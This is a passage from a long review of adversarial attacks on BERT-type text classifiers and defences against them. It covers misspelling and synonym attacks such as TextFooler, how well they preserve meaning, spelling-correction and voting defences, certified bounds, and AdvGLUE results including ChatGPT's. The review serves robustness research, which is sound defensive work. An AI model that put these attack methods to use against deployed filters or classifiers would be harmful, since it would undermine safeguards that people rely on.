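With pass-through, BERT receives three different inputs from the five misspellings, so the sensitivity is 3/5, or 0.6. With the neutral word, it receives two, so the sensitivity is 0.4. Without a recogniser, it receives five, so the sensitivity is 1.

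For a word-only classifier without a recogniser, all five become "unknown" and the sensitivity is only 0.2, but the classifier never receives the word "charming". A good defence therefore needs both low sensitivity and a low error rate. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests with all four edits, sensitivity for classifiers such as BERT was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word.

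Sensitivity is less useful for comparing kinds of edit, because it is divided by the number of misspellings. With pass-through, sensitivity was 39.6% for swaps and 19.2% for additions. If those averages applied to "beautiful", the six swaps would give the attacker two or three different inputs to try, while the 200 additions would give about 38, despite their lower sensitivity.

### Word recognition compared with adversarial training

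Pruthi and colleagues compared their recogniser with an existing spelling corrector, After the Deadline, and with two ways of retraining BERT. One added randomly misspelled reviews to the training data. The other, adversarial training, repeatedly attacked the model and added the misspellings that fooled it. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST under adversarial edits.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One swap | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
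|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 64.1% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 68.3% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 69.2% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 84.5% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 85.5% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3% | 89.1% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

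With the neutral word, swaps did not affect accuracy, as expected from a recogniser that ignores the order of the inner letters. When the attack could make one edit of any of the four types, the recogniser raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0%. The attack still succeeded on about 15% of the sentences that the defended model had classified correctly.

Adversarial training helped BERT slightly against one edit, but against two edits BERT did worse with it than with no defence. The retrained models fitted their training data well but failed on misspellings of words they had not seen misspelled before. The recogniser is given the correct form of every corrupted word in training, whereas a sentiment classifier gets only one label per sentence.

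Earlier results for adversarial training look better, but they depend on how the models were tested. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-based classifier on HotFlip's examples and attacked it again, the attack success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%. Li and colleagues reported that such training cut TextBugger's success rate against an LSTM on IMDB from 86.7% to 11.6%. The 11.6% appears to be the error rate on adversarial texts they had already generated, so a new search might well have found more errors.

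The recogniser can also lower accuracy on clean text. On paraphrase detection, the neutral-word version reduced BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84% because it changed some correctly spelled names. With pass-through, accuracy stayed at 89% on clean text and was 81.5% after two edits. The best way to handle unknown words therefore depends on whether the task needs those words.

### Teaching BERT about characters

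In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) changed BERT itself to make it handle typos better, since typos alter a word's tokens. When they deleted a random letter from each noun in one dataset, about 78% of the nouns had completely different tokens.

CharBERT adds a second channel to BERT that processes characters, and it combines the two channels after each of BERT's layers. This adds about 5 million weights to BERT's 110 million. During further pretraining on Wikipedia, the training program drops, adds or swaps letters in 15% of the words, and the character channel learns to predict the original words.

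Ma and colleagues tested the models by putting one random misspelling in each word of at least four letters. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, this changed about half of the words. On SQuAD 2.0, they misspelled only the questions. The SQuAD scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | QNLI accuracy, clean | QNLI accuracy, misspelled | SQuAD 2.0 F1, clean | SQuAD 2.0 F1, misspelled |
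|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 63.4% | 76.3 | 50.1 |
| BERT with adversarial pretraining | 90.8% | 75.8% | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 84.0% | 76.1% | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| CharBERT | 91.7% | 80.1% | 78.6 | 56.3 |

CharBERT did best in every column, though its F1 score on SQuAD still fell by more than 22 points. Adversarial pretraining on the same data, without the character channel, accounted for about 12 of the 17 points that CharBERT gained over BERT on misspelled QNLI text.

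This seems to conflict with Pruthi and colleagues' poor results for adversarial training, but Ma and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, with some 2.5 billion words, while Pruthi and colleagues retrained BERT on a few thousand film reviews. Ma and colleagues also tested on random misspellings, so their results don't show how CharBERT would do against misspellings chosen by an attacker.

The recogniser reduced clean accuracy much more here than on film reviews, by 6.7 points on QNLI and 12.8 on SQuAD. Ma and colleagues used a recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues had already trained. If it was trained on film reviews, it was probably a poor match for encyclopedia passages.

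Ma and colleagues also questioned the link between sensitivity and robustness, because CharBERT was both the most robust and the most sensitive model in their tests. They measured sensitivity by how far a misspelling moves the model's internal vector for a word, whereas Pruthi and colleagues counted how many different inputs an attacker can produce. The two findings are compatible, since a model could represent a typo quite differently from the correct word and still learn to treat both the same way.

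### Where spelling correction fails

Simple spelling correction stops many attacks. When Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's altered IMDB reviews through Microsoft's spelling checker, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and to 32.2% against Microsoft's. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, so an attacker could evade it by using more of them.

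Results for natural errors were less encouraging. Belinkov and Bisk corrected the text with the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker before translating it with Google Translate. For French, the BLEU score was 43.3 on clean text, 16.7 with natural errors and 21.4 after correction. For Czech, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often listed many possible forms of a Czech word, and the first was not necessarily right.

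In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested correctors on a wider range of changes, including lookalike characters, phonetic spellings ("izz dreyvinn" for "is driving"), missing vowels and missing spaces. They altered 400 sentences without using any model's answers and measured how well each system restored the originals. Their main measure, MoverScore, uses BERT to compare the meaning of two sentences, and higher scores are better.

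| Change | Spelling checker | Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | BERT-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Phonetic spelling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Altered spacing | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled inner letters | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The recogniser came close to BERT-Defense only on words with shuffled inner letters, whose order it ignores. It did poorly even on keyboard typos, although its training had included them. One reason may be that the new test also changed first and last letters, as in "caf" for "car". The recogniser relies on those letters, and Pruthi and colleagues' rules had left them unchanged.

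BERT-Defense needs no training on misspellings. It first compares each damaged word with the entries in BERT's vocabulary and gives higher probabilities to those that need fewer letter changes. It then masks one position at a time, has BERT predict the missing word from the context, and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. After several rounds, an early GPT model helps choose between ways of dividing the text into words. A version with added rules for particular changes, such as visual similarity between characters, restored sentences about as well as paid volunteers. It took about eight seconds per sentence, against 0.1 seconds for the recogniser.

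These scores measure how well a sentence is restored, and a classifier may still label a partly restored sentence correctly. BERT-Defense can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. It turned one badly damaged headline about China giving US regulators access into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The recogniser left most of the same headline as gibberish, which a person or a filter could flag as damaged.

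## Do the substituted words keep the meaning?

Readers can usually tell which word a typo like "beuatiful" stands for, but a synonym attack replaces the original word, which may change the meaning of the text. If "riveting" becomes "baffling" in a review, a classifier may be right to change its label. Two research groups asked people to judge the replacements, and both concluded that the attacks' published success rates greatly overstated BERT's weakness.

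### Four constraints on an altered text

Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model and satisfies certain constraints. They group these constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
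| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The attacker's aim determines which constraints matter. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who passes pirated documents to willing readers doesn't need to hide the alterations, as long as the text keeps its meaning. Researchers who developed synonym attacks generally aimed to satisfy all four constraints.

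### How people rated the examples

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM. For each pairing of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

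An automatic grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural, which the checker found 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. When workers judged whether single sentences from film reviews were real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

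One of TextFooler's examples badly breaks the semantic constraint. The original review praised filmmakers who "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. The altered sentence barely makes sense, and "baffling" and "sappy" are both unfavourable, so it is hard to call the new label an error.

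### What happened under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another would preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between words at 0.9. To set the minimum similarity between sentences, they generated examples at five levels and had workers rate them. They chose 0.98, where the workers agreed on average that the meaning was unchanged. TFAdjusted also rejects any replacement that adds a grammatical error. Its search method is the same as TextFooler's.

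| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success rate, TextFooler | Attack success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The target was a fine-tuned BERT in every case. The limit on word similarity caused most of the fall in the attack success rate. On MR, removing that limit raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence check instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

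TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack because its constraints on replacements were looser. When both searches ran under TextFooler's original constraints on MR, the genetic search succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%), though it needed about 40 times as many queries.

Both re-examinations report a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for TextFooler, as in the released code, rather than the 0.7 given in Jin and colleagues' paper, so the critics evaluated a looser attack than the published one. The code's faulty sentence check also seems to have had a large effect. When Hauser and colleagues corrected it to compare with the original text and left both thresholds unchanged, the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With the word minimum raised to 0.7 and a slightly lower sentence minimum, the rates were 22.5%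 and 42.6%.

### From single replacements to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues had workers judge individual replacements rather than whole texts. For TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, they collected 100 replacements as bare word pairs and another 100 in an 11-word window of context. Ten workers judged each bare pair and five judged each replacement in context, rating their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The word-pair form included test items with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch". In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a warning about this to the instructions.

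They called a replacement valid if its average score reached a threshold, and an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid. The table gives the results for replacements in context.

| Attack | Replacements scoring at least 5 ("somewhat agree") | Replacements scoring at least 6 ("agree") | Estimated share of valid attacks, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 12% | about 4% |
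| PWWS | 13% | 6% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 3% | under 2% |
| BAE | 3% | 2% | about 1% |

BAE did worst although it requires the highest sentence similarity of the four, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. PWWS's average score fell from 3.83 for word pairs alone to 2.70 in context. Its dictionary synonyms were often related to a sense of the original word that didn't fit the sentence.

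The last column comes from a calculation. If p is the probability that a single replacement is valid, and replacements are independent, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. Averaging over the number of replacements gives

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ P(attack makes i replacements) × pⁱ.

For TextFooler, p is 24% at a threshold of 5 and 12% at a threshold of 6.

| Replacements | All valid, threshold 5 | All valid, threshold 6 |
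|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.2% |

If, for example, 10% of successful attacks replaced one word, 15% two and 75% three, the share of valid attacks would be 2.4% + 0.9% + 1.0%, or about 4.3%. This mix is invented, but the result is close to the published estimate. From the four estimates, Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

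### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that replacements in the same text are not independent, but they argue that the estimate still overstates how well the attacks preserve meaning, for two reasons. A reader who accepts each change separately may feel that together they change the meaning. And the last replacement tends to be milder than the others, because three of the four attacks pick the most similar candidate when several would flip the label.

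The second reason is weaker than the first. When an attack replaces only one word, that word is also the last one replaced, so it is probably more acceptable than the average replacement. One-word attacks make up a large share of the valid cases, so the formula may undercount valid cases.

Valid replacements could also cluster in certain texts, such as those whose important words have close synonyms. In the extreme case, each text's replacements would be either all valid or all invalid. About 24% of TextFooler's attacks would then be valid instead of 4%, or somewhat more if the valid attacks tended to be short. The 96% figure is therefore uncertain, but even then roughly three quarters of the attacks would fail the test.

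The share of attacks that count as valid also depends on the threshold, and no threshold is obviously correct. With five workers per replacement, one low score can make a replacement invalid. For example, four scores of 5 and one of 1 average 4.2, which counts as invalid. Morris and colleagues' raters also disagreed a good deal. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer for an example.

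### Same meaning and same label

Both groups asked about meaning, but a classifier's job is to give the correct label, which can stay the same when the meaning changes. If a reviewer's "superb" becomes "decent", the review is less enthusiastic but still favourable, so a classifier that now labels it negative has made an error. It is rarer for the correct label to change while the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine such a case in a task of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" may change the correct label.

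Hauser and colleagues did not ask whether the correct label changed, so the figure of 96% to 99% does not estimate how often that happened. Jin and colleagues did ask, and their judges gave most of the altered texts the original label. That result is compatible with the later ones. Many of TextFooler's examples were probably clumsy or imprecise texts whose label a person could still work out.

The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. When testing a spam filter, keeping the label matters most, since a spammer hardly cares about losing a shade of meaning. The stricter standard, keeping the meaning, suits a claim that a model treats two synonyms differently, because that claim fails if the words are not synonyms.

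### Why the wording of the question matters

TextFooler's altered film reviews scored 0.91 out of 1 when Jin and colleagues asked raters about similarity, but its examples from the same dataset scored 3.37 on a five-point scale when Morris and colleagues asked about meaning. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second score is 0.59. The gap is large, although the target models differed and the scales are not strictly comparable.

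Morris and colleagues' explanation is that two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things. "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is unsafe" differ in one word, and a person could reasonably call them similar. Hauser and colleagues suspect that workers who compare two long documents won't look closely at a handful of changed words, so they showed workers a short passage with the changed word highlighted. Highlighting may also bias the judgments, because it leads workers to examine the word more closely than an ordinary reader would.

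### The errors that remain

Stricter constraints did not eliminate the errors. TFAdjusted still succeeded on 5% to 15% of the items, and some of its examples are hard to dispute. In the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd," the attack changed "film" to "films", and BERT's label went from negative to positive, though both versions advise against watching.

Hauser and colleagues found similar rates with different limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5% of AG News items and 11.1% of Yelp items. They argue that Morris and colleagues' thresholds are too strict, because workers accepted many replacements with lower scores. A stricter filter therefore discards some real errors along with the false ones. A better search also finds slightly more errors. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, genetic search raised the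 success rate on MR from 10.6% to 12.0%. But the examples that pass the filter average only about 4 out of 5 for meaning, so some of them are probably invalid. BERT does seem vulnerable to true synonyms, but on these tasks they appear to fool it on closer to one item in ten than nine in ten.

Hauser and colleagues also found that the median word TextFooler removed from AG News articles had appeared 736 times in the training data, while the median replacement had appeared 18 times. Of the removed words, 67% were proportionally more common in articles with the correct label than in those with any other label, compared with 25% of the replacements. Much of the attack's success may therefore come from words that were rare in BERT's fine-tuning data or appeared there mostly under a different label.

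### Training on altered texts

If unfamiliar words cause many of the errors, training on more varied wording should help. Jin and colleagues saw a small gain from training on TextFooler's own examples, but Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness when they repeated the experiment on MR with five training runs for each set of training data. Because results varied considerably between runs, Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model per dataset and seen a gain by chance.

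Generating the examples is also slow, so some researchers have tried faster substitutes. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained text classifiers on DeepWordBug's misspellings, which took 0.15 seconds each to produce, compared with 0.7 seconds for a TextFooler example. Training on the misspellings gave only limited protection against synonym attacks. The study classes TextFooler and PWWS as "realistic" attacks, but the human ratings do not support that description very well.

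Hauser and colleagues used random synonyms instead. For each training text, their program uses gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of the words in the text. It replaces each with a random word whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.5, favouring less similar candidates because attacks tend to use those. The model trains on both the original and the altered text. Because the method doesn't need to search for errors, it took under six hours on AG News, compared with about 160 hours for a method that generated adversarial examples throughout training.

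### Voting over altered copies

Their second step, applied when the model is in use, makes eight copies of each incoming text and replaces 40% of the words in each, apart from stop words, with random neighbours from the embedding. BERT scores all eight copies, and the program chooses the label with the highest total score. An adversarial text usually lies just past the boundary between two labels, so most random changes to it restore the correct label.

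| Defence | Clean accuracy (AG News / Yelp) | TextFooler's success rate (AG News / Yelp) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% / 97.3% | 85.0% / 90.5% |
| Adding stored TextFooler examples | 94.3% / 96.7% | 56.2% / 95.1% |
| Generating adversarial examples during training | 92.8% / 95.9% | 34.5% / 59.5% |
| Training on random substitutions | 94.8% / 97.1% | 52.4% / 29.8% |
| Random substitutions and voting | 93.8% / 96.6% | 3.9% / 4.4% |

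With both steps in place, PWWS and BERT-Attack also succeeded less than 5% of the time after Hauser and colleagues had restricted them to words with a similarity of at least 0.5.

These results come from an easier test than an attacker would pose in practice. The attacks searched for errors in BERT alone, and Hauser and colleagues then checked whether voting corrected them. An attacker who could query the whole system would search for texts that still cause errors after the vote. Hauser and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult because the random copies make the system's answers less useful for guiding the search, but they left testing it for later work.

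Defences that combine a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text call for some caution, because their effectiveness seems to vary widely with the details of the method. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists results for two such defences on IMDB reviews under TextFooler. A BERT classifier with SAFER was 9.5% accurate, no better than the 10.3% of an undefended BERT, while Text-CRS reached 84.4%.

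### Certified bounds

The evidence for all the defences so far comes from tests against particular attacks. A certificate is instead a mathematical proof that no permitted replacement can change the label. Trying every combination is impractical, because a 20-word sentence with eight permitted synonyms for each word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 quintillion.

Interval bound propagation, which researchers applied to word substitution in 2019, avoids this by calculating with ranges. It draws a box around the vectors of a word and its synonyms, then calculates the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no permitted replacement can change the answer. The boxes also contain many points that match no actual word, so the method often fails to certify texts that are safe. It requires a lot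 of computation for large networks, and training for it can reduce clean accuracy. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on IMDB, an LSTM variant that reads text in both directions fell from 89.1% to 77.6%.

Bouri and Saoud instead limit how sensitive the network is. Let F be a part of the network, x its numerical input and M a table of numbers, the growth bound matrix. The entry M_ij is at least as large as the steepest possible slope of output i with respect to input j. If a substitution changes each input by δ_j, then

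|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

For instance, if the entries are 0.5 and 0.2 and the changes are 0.3 and 0.4, the output can move by at most 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which pushes the network towards smaller slopes.

The inequality limits how far F's output can move. Guaranteeing a label also requires showing that this movement is too small to close the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest. F is also only part of a classifier. It is the convolutional layer in one network, and a single step in an LSTM or in S4, a state-space model that also reads text in sequence. In Bouri and Saoud's BERT experiments, BERT supplies the word vectors, and the bound applies to the network that receives them, not to BERT's own layers. One substitution can change BERT's vectors for every word in the text, and the bound doesn't limit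 the size of those changes. The defended model's 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler is an impressive test result, but it does not certify BERT.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second table, T, that limits how quickly the slopes themselves change. They derive it for LSTMs and convolutional networks only. The new bound is

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

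For any given network, this limit is looser than the earlier one, which holds without the second term. Any benefit must come from how the extra penalty affects training.

Both papers also describe test results as "certified robust accuracy". The 2025 figure of 84.3% on IMDB equals the model's accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches over combinations of replacements. The 2026 figure of 90.7% is also accuracy under PSO, for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. It counts only questions that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model's accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, so it kept the correct label on roughly 57% of all questions. The older method scored 67.3% on the same task. If that figure counts all sampled questions, as its description suggests, the newer method did worse, even though its reported figure is 23.4 points higher.

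Certificates of this kind also depend on a list of permitted synonyms. In both papers, the list contains up to eight of a word's nearest neighbours in a standard embedding. The certificates don't cover attacks that use words outside the list or delete words. The list can also include words that differ in meaning. If it treats "riveting" and "baffling" as synonyms, a certified model has to give the same label to a favourable review and an unfavourable one.

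## Adversarial GLUE, from BERT to generative models

By 2021, researchers had published many attacks on text classifiers, but each study used its own copy of a model and its own limits on the edits. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, AdvGLUE, which is an altered version of part of GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. AdvGLUE is one of the few tests with published results for both BERT-type classifiers and chatbots, though its design makes those results hard to compare.

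### How the benchmark works

AdvGLUE covers five tasks. Three appeared in the earlier experiments: film-review sentiment (SST-2), textual entailment (MNLI, the MultiNLI dataset) and deciding whether a text contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The other two are RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, and QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

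The altered texts come from 14 sources. Five are attacks on words:

- TextBugger, which here makes only typos
- TextFooler
- BERT-Attack
- SememePSO, which takes substitutes from a database of word meanings
- CompAttack, a white-box attack that mixes the other methods

Five more sources rephrase whole sentences or add a distraction to them, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The last four are collections of difficult items that people wrote or generated from templates, for example to test arithmetic or negation.

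The word attacks search for changes that fool a particular model. Wang, Xu and colleagues used a fine-tuned BERT, a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a later model with nearly the same design) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three and the attack had changed no more than 15% of its words. Five annotators, who had each got at least 85% of a set of practice items right, then labelled each remaining text. A text entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose its original label. The researchers did not apply these checks to the distractions or the human-written items, because the labels for those were already reliable.

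The test set has 4,978 items, including 933 typos from TextBugger and 431 substitutions from TextFooler. It is hidden, so developers have to upload their model to a server to get a score. A public development set is about a tenth as large.

### Scores of fine-tuned models

Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GLUE's ordinary training data and averaged its scores over the tasks. The last two columns cover only TextFooler's adversarial synonyms and TextBugger's adversarial typos.

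| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Synonyms | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 42.02 | 31.96 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 43.07 | 45.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 56.54 | 57.19 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 60.04 | 67.94 |
| ALBERT-XXlarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 66.71 | 67.61 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 65.07 | 74.87 |

BERT lost about 52 points and DeBERTa about 32. BERT did 10 points worse on typos than on synonyms, while DeBERTa did 10 points better. DeBERTa led by 23 points on synonyms and 43 on typos. It differs from BERT in its architecture, tokenizer and pretraining, and the scores don't show which of these helped.

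Unlike the other models, T5 writes its label out as text. It scored between RoBERTa and ALBERT, so there is no sign here that generating the answer makes a model much more or much less robust.

Even DeBERTa scored well below humans. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured human performance by comparing one random annotator's label with the majority label, and the two matched on 85% to 92% of the items, depending on the task. SMART, a training method meant to make a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input, raised RoBERTa's score only from 50.21 to 53.71 and lowered BERT's from 33.68 to 30.29.

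### Why BERT was bound to score low

The way Wang, Xu and colleagues chose the items lowers BERT's score. Every word-level item had fooled the BERT model they attacked, so that model would score 0% on those items. The BERT in the table is a new copy, which they trained with a different random seed. Mein and colleagues found that a new copy can get many of the examples that fooled another copy right. But AdvGLUE's transfer check removes many of the examples that a new copy would get right, and the new copy was only 33.0% accurate on SST-2.

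If the edits only made the reviews harder to understand, BERT's accuracy should fall towards the roughly 50% expected from guessing, but not far below it. A score of 33% suggests that the selection favoured items that push BERT-type models towards the wrong label.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B each get 300 of the same 1,000 altered texts wrong, and 100 of those texts fool both. The two models are equally robust, but if a tester keeps only the 300 texts that fool A, A scores 0% and B scores 67%. If the tester keeps the texts that fool B instead, the scores are reversed.

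Wang, Xu and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the items expose weaknesses that many models share. They point out that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, even though they used RoBERTa to build the benchmark and not ELECTRA. This shows that the items transfer to other models, but a model can still have an advantage if it was not used to select them. ELECTRA's lower average also comes entirely from two tasks, MNLI and RTE. It matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three.

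RoBERTa's score is better evidence that BERT is unusually fragile. Two of the three models in the transfer check were RoBERTa models, so the selection should have lowered RoBERTa's score at least as much as BERT's. Yet RoBERTa scored 16.5 points higher overall, 14.5 higher on synonyms and 25 higher on typos. BERT is probably less robust than its successors, though AdvGLUE can't measure the gap for models that weren't used in the selection.

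### Why nine in ten examples failed the checks

In their abstract, Wang, Xu and colleagues state that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Their breakdown of the word-level attacks doesn't support that. The figures in the table are averages across the five attacks, given as shares of all the texts that had fooled a model.

| Task | Failed to transfer | Too many changed words | Rejected by annotators | Kept |
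|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |

The two automatic checks removed between 77% and 85% of the examples, though the paper's main text gives 60% to 80%. Some of the removed examples may have been valid, such as texts that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa, or texts in which the attack changed 20% of the words. Annotators rejected only 10% to 14% of the original examples, and they never saw most of the rest.

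The annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples that reached them, depending on the task. These examples aren't a fair sample of what the attacks produce. The limit on changed words had already removed the most heavily altered texts, which were probably invalid more often than the others. The transfer check has the opposite effect, because texts whose meaning really changed are especially likely to pass it. If an attack turns "riveting" into "baffling", for example, every good model should change its answer.

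Annotators rejected synonym substitutions more often than typos. Of the examples that reached them, they rejected 57% to 78% from TextFooler and 22% to 54% from TextBugger, and the share was higher for TextFooler on all five tasks. This fits the findings of Morris and colleagues and of Hauser and colleagues that many of TextFooler's "synonyms" change the meaning.

### ChatGPT on the public items

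Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, gave the public AdvGLUE items to ChatGPT a few months after its release. The test was small because OpenAI did not yet offer a way to query ChatGPT automatically. The researchers used no solved examples in the prompts and processed some answers by hand, because generative models don't always reply with one of the permitted labels.

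They call their results attack success rates, but they list 50% for random guessing between two labels, which is an error rate. The table converts their figures to accuracy. For comparison, the last column gives the results of a DeBERTa model that Wang, Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned for each task and scored on the hidden test set.

| Task | Public items | ChatGPT | DeBERTa-large, no fine-tuning on GLUE for the test | DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned (hidden items) |
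|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 60.1% | 33.1% | 57.9% |
| QQP | 78 | 82.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| MNLI | 121 | 67.8% | 35.5% | 58.4% |
| QNLI | 148 | 65.5% | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RTE | 81 | 75.3% | 39.5% | 79.0% |

ChatGPT beat the other nine models in the 2023 test on all five tasks, but the classifiers among them were at a disadvantage. Wang, Hu and colleagues used ready-made versions of DeBERTa, which had some earlier training on similar sentence pairs for the last three tasks. The fine-tuned DeBERTa did better than these versions by about 25 points on SST-2 and 39 points on RTE. ChatGPT leads the fine-tuned model by 2 points on SST-2 and is slightly behind it on RTE. With so few items, sampling error alone is about 8 or 9 points in either direction on these two tasks. ChatGPT does seem to have been ahead on QQP.

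Some of the other results don't measure robustness. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, had identical error rates on all five tasks, probably because they gave one answer to nearly every item in a task. They would probably have done the same without any typos or synonyms. Label counts published by Wang, Xu and colleagues support this explanation. Of the 78 public QQP items, 46 are pairs with different meanings, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would be wrong on 59.0%. Of the 81 RTE items, 46 have the label "not entailment", so a program that always answered "entailment" would be wrong on 56.8%. Both figures match the two models' error rates exactly, and the SST-2 and QNLI figures fit the same pattern.

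Testing accuracy on the unaltered items would have revealed this. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes such a test and reports how far each model's accuracy drops from the original GLUE items to the corresponding AdvGLUE items. It also varies the task description and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) to see whether they affect the results.

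### AdvGLUE++ and PromptBench

The original AdvGLUE items target BERT and RoBERTa. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), AdvGLUE++, which researchers use alongside DecodingTrust, adds items aimed at newer large language models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used the sentiment, question-pair and entailment items from AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models. The altered items came from the same kinds of attack as those in AdvGLUE, including TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO.

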